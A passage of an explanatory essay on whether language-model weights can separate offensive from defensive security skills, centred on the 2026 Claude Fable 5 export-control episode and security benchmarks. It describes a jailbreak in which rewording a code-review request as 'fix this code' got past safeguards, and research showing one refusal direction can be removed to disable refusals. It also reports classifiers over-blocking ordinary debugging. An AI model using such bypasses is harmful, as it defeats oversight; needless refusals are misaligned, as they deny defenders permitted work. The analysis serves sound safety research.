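# Can a language model's weights separate offensive from defensive security capability?

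## What is the claim, and what would count as separation?

Capable large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now find flaws in a program's source code, write repairs, and sometimes write code that uses a flaw to break in. Both defenders and attackers want these skills. A developer would like to offer the defensive skills to everyone and withhold the offensive ones, but people who work on security and AI disagree about whether anyone can build a model that way.

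In June 2026 the disagreement became a matter of US government policy. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon got it to do security work that it had at first refused, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the Amazon findings, responded that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Whether she is right depends a good deal on what counts as removing it.

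### The Fable 5 episode

Since April, Anthropic had given its strongest hacking models, the Mythos class, only to vetted organisations in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the first public version. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. They differed in their safeguards, mainly safety classifiers, which are separate systems that inspect requests or answers and block some of them without changing the main model.

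Amazon would not discuss the details of what its researchers found. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and from Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked for a review (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026). Both accounts therefore come from one side of the dispute.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris reports that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and added new code with deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (a less capable Claude model) to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 declined. When they changed the instruction to "fix this code", Fable 5 wrote patches. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

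Two details make the result slightly less harmless than those three words suggest. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that someone could develop the test scripts further into proof-of-concept code, a small program that shows a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model itself produced such a demonstration in one case. Moussouris also stressed that the research paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

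According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings with officials on 11 June. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards) or withdraw the models. That afternoon, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

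Officials gave more than one reason for acting. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic and Moussouris deny this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards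 and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic defended itself mostly by arguing that the technique gave attackers little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as a narrow jailbreak that had found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

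A technical disagreement underlay the quarrel over manners and phone calls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved" and alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic never refused. Moussouris held that there was nothing to fix and that a serious attempt at a fix would do damage.

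### Moussouris's argument

Her post is short and she leaves some steps unstated. Laid out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To repair a flaw, a model has to find it. A model that could not see what was wrong with a file could not patch it.
2. To check the repair, somebody needs a test that behaves one way on the broken code and another way on the mended code. Writing such a test usually means writing something that sets off the flaw.
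3. Defenders do both of these things every day. The requests that got through Fable 5's safeguards were therefore ordinary defensive requests, and in her view they got through because they were.
4. So the ability on show, in her words, "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches".
5. The same goes for every other capable model, including foreign ones that US export controls cannot reach.

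The first three steps are hard to fault, and her opponents can accept them. Kahn, from the other side, also observed that the model had to find the vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to find them. If finding and fixing are inseparable, a defender will conclude that the model must stay available, while an official who worries about Chinese military intelligence can conclude that it must stay restricted. Choosing between the two then depends on who gains more from the shared ability.

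In the days after the directive, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter that dealt mainly with that second question. The signatories, who numbered 126 when SC Media covered the letter, asked the government to lift the controls. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, named other models that could do the same code review, and warned that Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind. They also said that secure code review should not count as an offensive capability.

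This is a different argument from Moussouris's, although she signed the letter and people often conflate the two. The signatories' main point was that suppressing the ability in one model achieves little while a dozen others have it. That argument doesn't depend on the ability being hard to remove, and Moussouris's doesn't depend on any model besides Fable 5 having it. The letter also had critics within the profession. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said that its statements contradicted each other. The signatories' complaint that the government had taken the best models away from defenders is in tension with their claim that these models were nothing special, though Korman may have had a different contradiction in mind.

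Stamos himself drew a finer distinction in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to produce proofs of concept, which help both attackers and defenders, and that only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attack chains. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and it is mostly the safeguards around the model that keep Fable's users from producing attack chains. The pair therefore tells us very little about whether a model can be made to lack purely offensive skills while keeping the shared ones.

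Defenders want more than code review, which complicates Stamos's line a little. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos on its own live code and found that the model could chain minor bugs together and write proof-of-concept code to see which were exploitable. Mozilla credited the earlier Mythos Preview with identifying 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla then fixed in one Firefox release.

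### What Anthropic changed, and what it left alone

Anthropic got its models back by training a better classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which is also on Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration. For this behaviour, the block therefore mostly changes which model handles the request.

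Moussouris claimed vindication in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, writing that slower defenders were exactly what she had warned of. She has a point that defenders are being slowed, since Anthropic admits it, but outsiders can say little about how much. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but its redeployment post gives no matching figure for the new classifier. A block rate above 99% also seems at odds with her statement that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", unless she meant a stricter standard by "meaningfully".

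The episode made her claim about capability famous but didn't test it, because the classifier is separate from the model. In its public account of those two weeks, Anthropic described no attempt to change Fable 5 itself so that it would be worse at attack but just as good at repair.

### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

Testing the claim means examining the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. To set the weights during training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted what came next, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words.

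Nobody assigns skills to particular weights by hand, and a skill is usually spread over many weights, so there is no separate file of attack skills to delete. According to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire functioning model. Fable customers never see the weights; they send prompts over the internet and get answers back. Other developers, including the makers of Kimi, publish their weights for anyone to download and alter.

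Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It can change the model's capability, meaning how well it can perform a task, and it can change whether the model uses that capability. These two changes look alike from outside. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model on thousands of polite refusals to requests for attacks. The model will come to refuse similar requests, while its knowledge of attacks stays more or less intact. A low score on a hacking test is therefore weak evidence of low capability if the model was refusing to take part, so a careful tester first finds a way to get the model to perform as well as it can.

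The Amazon test shows how easily these are confused. Fable 5 "refused" to review the code, but Anthropic says users experience a classifier's block as the model refusing. It is unclear from public accounts whether the refusal came from the weights or from a separate system in front of them. Either way, the model had the ability, because it used that ability a moment later.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model by changing its weights, while keeping the rest. It requires two sets of examples: a forget set, which the model should fail on afterward, and a retain set, which it must handle as well as before. Common problems are collateral damage, in which the model also loses abilities it should keep, and relearning, in which the removed skill returns after further training, which is often brief.

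Moussouris's argument can be put in these terms. Suppose a researcher wanted Fable 5 to unlearn how to do what it did for Amazon. Requests to find a flaw and write code that triggers it would go in the forget set, and requests to repair a flaw and test the repair would go in the retain set, but many examples would belong in both.

The offensive side can be split into vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse. Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working way to make the software do what the attacker wants. Everything in the Amazon report except the one demonstration concerned discovery, which is also what her reasoning covers best.

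### Four standards of separation

People who say a model can or cannot separate attack from defence may mean any of four things, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. **Selective refusal.** The model declines offensive requests and answers defensive ones, whatever it is able to do. A tester counts two kinds of error: attacks that the model helped with, and false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests.
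2. **Selective capability.** The model is poor at offensive tasks and good at defensive ones, even when it tries its best at both. Here the tester compares scores on the two kinds of task before and after the developer intervenes.
3. **Either one, against hostile prompts.** The separation holds when a user is trying to break it by rewording, role-play, splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, or automated trial and error. The user can change only what goes into the model.
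4. **Either one, after retraining.** The separation holds when somebody has the weights and fine-tunes them to bring the offensive behaviour back.

Training a model to refuse is less likely to meet the third standard than removing the skill from its weights. A model that refuses still has the skill, and the right wording may get past the refusal, as "fix this code" did. A skill that is truly missing from the weights is harder to recover through prompting, although a determined user can supply part of it by pasting a textbook chapter or a worked example into the prompt. The fourth standard matters most for models with published weights, because an attacker would ordinarily have to steal the weights of a closed model like Fable 5 first.

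Moussouris switches between the first two standards in her post. Her claim that the "behavior" cannot be fixed is about what the model will do, which depends on refusal (or classifiers), while her claim that the "capability" cannot be removed is about what the model is able to do. Evidence against one claim is not necessarily evidence against the other.

### What "impossible" could mean

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It might mean that separation is physically impossible for any set of weights, that suitable weights may exist but nobody knows how to find them, or that separation is possible only with some loss of ability, more false refusals or extra expense. Which of these meanings is plausible depends on the standard used for separation.

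For selective refusal, the strongest sense applies only when an attacker and a defender give the model the same input. A dual-use request is one that both could make in the same words. If both paste the same file, type "fix this code" and reveal nothing else about themselves, no arrangement of weights can make the model systematically refuse one and serve the other. Where the wording or context differs, a developer can draw a line between what the model refuses and what it serves, with some errors. Fable 5's safeguards originally drew that line between "review" and "fix". Anthropic then moved it, which blocked more debugging.

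Selective capability is less clear-cut. For discovery, separation is close to strictly impossible, because if a model can repair flaws in code it has never seen, anyone can compare the file before and after the repair and see where the flaw was. This reasoning is weaker for exploit development, because building a reliable exploit is a different task from locating the flaw and can be much harder. Whether a model could be excellent at patching and hopeless at exploitation has to be tested by experiment. Moussouris's second step, about tests that trigger the flaw, extends her argument to the boundary of exploit development and may cover a small part of it.

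With hostile prompts, the different senses blur even within one company's statements. On 12 June Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible" for any developer, which describes present methods. On 30 June it wrote that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible", which sounds more permanent. In practice, the company tries to keep jailbreaks narrow, so that each unlocks one specific behaviour, and to ensure that universal ones, which unlock a whole range, take a lot of time and effort to find. Some officials reportedly demanded the absolute version in June: guardrails that nobody can bypass. Herrera and Nolan noted that many experts know of no technical fix that would achieve this.

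Absolute separation can't survive retraining, almost by definition, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach an offensive skill to any model able to learn it, or train a new model from nothing. Removal can still be judged by how much harder it makes the skill to restore. It achieved little if an afternoon and a few hundred examples are enough to bring the skill back, and as much as it could if restoring the skill takes about as much data and computing power as teaching it to a model that never had it.

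One model that patches well and exploits badly would refute the claim that no such weights can exist, while any number of failed attempts would show only that the methods tried so far do not work. Claims about how much defensive skill is lost need numbers, and Moussouris says only "worse". If a developer could remove most of a model's skill at exploit development and lose one patch in a hundred, her sentence would still be literally true, but most people would call the result a success. If half the patches were lost, she would be right in every sense that matters to a defender.

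## Do attack and defence use the same skills?

The more work attack and defence have in common, the more patches a developer would lose by removing a model's attack skills. Security specialists divide the life of a software flaw into steps, and a very simple flaw can show which steps attackers and defenders share.

### One flaw, from discovery to intrusion

Suppose a program reads a name from a file and copies it into a 64-byte block of memory without checking its length. A name longer than 64 bytes overwrites whatever the program stores next to that block.

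Discovery means noticing that the check is missing. To reproduce the flaw, someone makes a file with a name several hundred bytes long, opens it and watches the program crash. The patch is a line or two that compares the length with the space available and rejects anything too long. The developer tests the patch by opening the same file again. The patch passes if the program rejects that file without crashing and still opens ordinary files. Careful projects keep the file as a regression test, which they rerun after every change in case someone has reintroduced the flaw by accident.

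So the same file demonstrates the flaw and tests the repair. Moussouris's second step relied on this, and she is right about flaws of this kind, because a model that can't produce the file can't check its own patch unless someone else supplies the file.

A single crash file is too weak a test of a patch. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) warn in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that passing one proof-of-concept test does not show whether a patch fixes the root cause. A patch that rejected only names of exactly the length in the test file would pass and leave the flaw in place. A careful defender therefore wants several different ways to trigger the flaw, and finding them requires thinking more like an attacker.

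Reproduction can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with attack or defence. In *ReproBench* (2026), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave AI agents only a flaw's catalogue number and asked them to rebuild the vulnerable system from scratch. Only 5.3% of flaw-model pairs ended in a real reproduction. In 45.3% of runs, the agent built a simulation of the flaw instead. Much of the difficulty was in reconstructing the environment, which is closer to system administration than to hacking.

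Exploit development starts from the crash, but it requires work that the developer who adds the length check doesn't have to do. The crash shows only that the program overwrote something it shouldn't have. To take control of the machine, an attacker has to turn that accident into a precise and useful change, get past the protections that modern systems include to prevent this, and make the result work reliably on somebody else's computer. Attackers often have to combine several flaws to do this.

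An intruder must also pick a target, get in, move from one computer to the next and stay unnoticed. There is little evidence about how well models can stay unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks where setting off security alerts carries no penalty, and says it therefore cannot be sure that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, could attack well-defended systems.

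In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview crashed programs far more often than it took control of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, ran models against about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest tiers and reached the top tier on ten targets. It also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart. It could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, but the maintainers can repair the flaw without one.

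For other flaws, reproducing the flaw is much closer to exploiting it. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, once failed to check whether a user who asked to delete a project belonged to the organisation that owned it. An attacker could exploit this by logging in and deleting somebody else's project. Reproducing a missing permission check like this is practically the same act as exploiting it, so a developer could not remove one skill and keep the other.

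### BountyBench

The Lunary flaw comes from *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores attack and defence on the same software. It uses 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw had three tasks. In Detect, the agent got the code with no hint about the flaw and had to submit an exploit that worked on the current version and failed on a patched one. In Exploit, it got a description of the flaw and had to write a working exploit. In Patch, it got a description and had to repair the code.

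To grade a patch, the benchmark reruns the ordinary tests and then launches the exploit against the repaired code. The patch succeeds if the tests still pass and the exploit fails.

An agent here is a model plus a harness, the program that lets the model read files and run commands. Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, giving each up to three attempts per task. Three used coding harnesses sold by AI companies, and five used a simpler custom harness in which the model typed commands directly.

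| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI (o3-high) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom (o3-high) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom (Gemini 2.5) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom (Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
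| Custom (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Across all the agents, the correlation between the Exploit and Patch columns is about 0.12, where 1 would mean that the scores rise in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. Among only the five agents with the custom harness, it is about 0.80. We would expect this difference if attack and defence skills do rise together and the choice of harness hides it, but five agents are far too few to be confident.

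The table lists OpenAI's o3 twice. It patched 90% of the flaws in Codex CLI but only 35% in the custom harness, while its exploit scores differed by just ten points. The weights were the same, so nearly all of the difference in patching must come from the tools and instructions around them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial harnesses' file-editing tools help with patches but do little for exploits. Refusals may also have widened the gap. The model declined 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and 0.37% of the time in the custom harness, where the prompt described it as a cybersecurity expert on a bug bounty.

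Zhang and colleagues liken the task behind the Exploit column to an organisation reproducing a bug report, and for flaws like Lunary's it involves little more than that. A high correlation with patching would therefore support Moussouris's claim about the early steps that attack and defence share, but it would be weak evidence about the ability to take over a machine.

### EVMbench

Smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, allow a stricter test, because an exploit succeeds only if it moves the money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark that the company built with the investment firm Paradigm from 40 past security audits. Agents search contracts for flaws that human auditors had found, repair flawed contracts without breaking them, or drain funds from contracts on a private test blockchain.

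According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on exploitation, at 72%, and fixed 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 led on detection with 45.6%. OpenAI now lists 117 flaws in the benchmark, down from 120 in the first version, and puts GPT-5.3-Codex at 71.0% on exploitation, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, reviewed the dataset and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice.

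The leading agent in EVMbench was better at exploiting than at patching, while the commercial agents in BountyBench were better at patching. I doubt that this reflects a real difference between the models, because BountyBench's Patch task gives the agent the flaw's location and EVMbench's doesn't. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken, it patched 90.2% of the flaws. The same kind of hint raised its exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and further hints about the grading raised it to 95.8%. The researchers concluded that finding the flaws was the main bottleneck for both patching and exploiting.

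*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) weakens that evidence for a shared skill. It reran the detection and exploitation tasks with more combinations of model, harness and settings, and the two rankings diverged. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 at detection and joint fourth of 15 at exploitation. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came fourth at detection and tenth at exploitation. Across the 15 combinations that did both tasks, the correlation between detection and exploitation is about 0.05.

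Peng and colleagues then collected 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, too recently for any of the models to have trained on them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade. But five agents failed in all 110 attempts to carry out the thefts on a copy of the blockchain from just before each attack. Typically they read code for hours without settling on a plan, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the necessary steps in order.

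This is the clearest case in these benchmarks of agents finding vulnerabilities without exploiting them, but the result dates from March 2026 and the conditions were strict. Each agent had six hours, received no hints and had to end with a profit. Stronger models appeared within weeks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested in Anthropic's own smart-contract benchmark, although those contracts were hacked between 2020 and 2025, so the model's training data could have included accounts of the hacks.

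### What a correlation can show

Leaving out one combination, Claude Opus 4.6, changes the 0.05 to about −0.42. Most combinations were run only once, and the exploit score was based on only 24 flaws. GPT-5.2 scored from 16.7% to 37.5% on exploitation depending on its reasoning setting, with no change to its weights. Variation that large could easily hide a real relation between the two skills.

Even if a large, clean study found a correlation of 0.9 between the two skills, it wouldn't follow that they share mechanisms inside the model. Newer models generally have more computing power and better data behind them, so they improve at most things at once. Their French and chemistry also improve together, but nobody concludes from this that a developer couldn't damage one without damaging the other.

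A low correlation would be just as hard to interpret. Two tasks can require the same understanding of code, but if one has an extra, difficult stage at the end, scores will differ when models get stuck there. The size of the code also affects scores. A table in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives best scores of 78.8% on one patching benchmark and 22.3% on another. This gap between two defensive benchmarks is wider than many people would expect between defence and attack.

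The benchmarks can provide an example of a system that patches well and exploits badly. Codex CLI with o4-mini, which scored 90% on patching and 32.5% on exploiting, is a candidate, though a weak one because of the refusals. Testing whether the skills can be separated within a given model requires changing its weights and measuring both skills before and after.

### The case that the skills are one

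Many practitioners would question the distinction between offensive and defensive skills. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at the security start-up Aisle, says in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that security "isn’t a field where offensive and defensive capabilities are separated". She says the capability that helps with exploits also helps with repair, incident response and secure code review, and that planning a proper defence requires understanding how severe an attack would be.

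Baloo's company benefits from wide access to these models, but as far as I can tell she describes her trade accurately. However, her claim is about what a security team needs. A team could need both skills and get them from two different models, so her claim doesn't settle whether one set of weights can have one skill without the other.

Zhuo and colleagues make an argument that bears more directly on the weights. They argue that many attacks depend on reasoning from first principles about where a system is weak and how to exploit it, rather than on memorised exploit text, and that a model does this with the same general reasoning and programming ability that makes it useful to defenders. On this view, deleting every exploit from the training data would leave the source of the attacking ability intact, while removing that source would ruin the model for everyone.

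I find this the most persuasive version of the argument, and Anthropic's experience fits it. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They say the "same improvements" made the model substantially better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't check what was in the training data, but it isn't an obviously convenient thing for a developer to admit.

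Later in the same paper, Zhuo and colleagues make a proposal that seems hard to reconcile with their argument. They want organisations to keep offensive agents inside sealed test networks, turn the agents' findings into patches and regression tests, and use these to train "defensive-only agents" that can be "safely released". If attack skill is simply general reasoning applied to software, it is unclear what would make such an agent defensive-only. They may mean that it would lack the attacker's tools, since they also say it would not inherit an attacker's "dangerous action space". But anyone who obtained the weights could supply the tools. The paper reports no experiment with such an agent, so the proposal offers little evidence that the two skills can be separated.

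### The case that they are distinct

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that readers "must be careful not to conflate" vulnerability discovery and exploit development, because the evidence for a leap in one is much better than for the other.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks is explicitly about defence, so we can't tell from the index whether defensive skill improved as much.

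The evidence on discovery is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the models, and more searching finds more flaws whatever the model. Earlier models also appear to have been good at finding flaws. Aisle, Baloo's company, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned.

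Anthropic's Firefox tests separate finding flaws from exploiting them more sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the browser that Mozilla then fixed, and Anthropic had the model try to build an exploit from each. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding these bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Carlini and colleagues repeated the test.

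Opus 4.6 is therefore the closest example here of a model that repairs well and exploits badly. It exploits badly because it wasn't yet good enough for the harder task, not because anyone removed the skill. The next big improvement in general ability appears to have closed most of the gap, which suggests to me that exploitation is harder than repair but that both skills come from the same general ability. Opus 4.6 doesn't show whether a developer can hold a model's exploitation skills at that level while its repair skills keep improving.

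Opus 4.6 did well at some kinds of exploitation. Peng and colleagues found that it scored 58.3% on EVMbench's exploit tasks, second among the 15 combinations. Browser exploits have to get past layers of protection that smart contracts mostly lack. The tasks grouped under "exploit development" differ about as much as the Lunary deletion and the takeover of an operating system, so a developer who wants to remove that capability has to specify which tasks matter.

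Removing a model's exploit skills would also hurt defenders somewhat. Epoch credits Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The model's ability to chain minor bugs together also helped Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks decide what to fix first. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who co-wrote the Epoch analysis, expects discovery to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 while patches spread slowly. He thinks exploitation favours attackers, except in one defensive use. If he is right, exploit development is the skill to try to remove, and doing so would mainly make it harder for defenders to check and rank flaws, rather than to write patches.

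### Skill and permission

Some of what people call offensive is a matter of authorisation rather than skill. A penetration tester hired by a bank to break into its network may run the same exploit against the same machine as a thief, but with the bank's consent. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that offence and defence are not intrinsic to an AI technology and depend on how people develop, deploy and control it.

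Development is on that list, so their point is consistent with a developer building a model that is weaker at some tasks. But whichever skills the developer chooses, the weights cannot contain the fact that a particular user has a contract. The user can claim to have one in the prompt, truthfully or not, and a dual-use request can be worded the same way whether or not the contract exists.

Attackers can also use output that a model produced for an authorised user. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws that are public but that some users haven't yet patched. It notes that the patch itself shows attackers how to find the bug, and an attacker who has read it can look for machines that still run the old version. A model that could write patches but not exploits would still give attackers this help. Removing exploit skill would make the attacker's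 next step harder, but it would also deny that skill to the bank's tester.

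## Can training make a model refuse attack requests and answer defence requests?

To make a model refuse selectively, a developer only has to teach it which requests to refuse, not separate its ability to develop exploits from its ability to patch. Weights can hold such a rule, since chatbots already decline to explain bomb-making. It is less clear how finely the rule can distinguish between security requests.

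### How developers train refusal

Initial training does not make a model refuse reliably, so developers usually train it to refuse in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on example answers written by people or other models, such as a short refusal for a request to write ransomware and a full explanation for a question about a firewall log.

Example answers show the model only what to do, so developers then train it on comparisons, which also show it what to avoid. Each request comes with two answers, one marked as better. The refusal is better if somebody asks for a worm that will spread through a company's network, but the explanation is better if they ask how a worm spreads so that they can block it. Developers need plenty of both kinds of comparison, because a model that sees only correct refusals can do well in training by refusing anything that mentions worms.

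Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a common way to train on such pairs. It adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

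- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one.
- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives answer $y$ to request $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely the model must stick to the frozen copy. A larger value means smaller changes.
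- $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.22.

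The formula contains nothing about attack or defence, so the model learns the boundary between them only from the pairs. Suppose the patch is the preferred answer in half the pairs for a dual-use request, and the refusal is preferred in the other half. The two halves push the model equally in opposite directions, and the loss is lowest when the model doesn't shift towards either answer, even if more pairs with the same split are added.

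Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often another model that applies a written policy. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI moved towards "safe completions", where the grader judges whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request should be refused, so the model can give partial help.

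OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions, along with rules for spotting attacks in logs. This is more useful than a flat refusal, but a defender who wanted to test a patch would still lack an exploit to test it with.

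### What refusal looks like inside a model

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word fragment. Researchers treat these lists as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to a hidden state or remove from it while the model runs.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. In 13 open chat models, removing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The same direction worked across different kinds of harm.

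This finding shows that refusal is vulnerable to tampering, since one small edit disables it. It is weaker evidence about how selective refusal can be, because a model could sort requests very finely in its early layers and still express every refusal through one shared signal near the end.

Two papers from 2025 found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging and found several that control refusal, some of which operate independently of one another. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model's assessment of whether a request is harmful has a different direction from the one that produces the refusal. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as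 harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction made them refuse without changing that assessment. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal even though the model still registered the request as harmful.

So a model may answer wrongly at the boundary because it misjudges the request, or because it judges correctly but fails to act on that judgment. Better training pairs might help with either problem. But these experiments compared plainly harmful requests with plainly harmless ones. A model that can tell those apart may still have no internal signal that separates an attacker's port scan from a defender's.

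### Making refusal depend on the category

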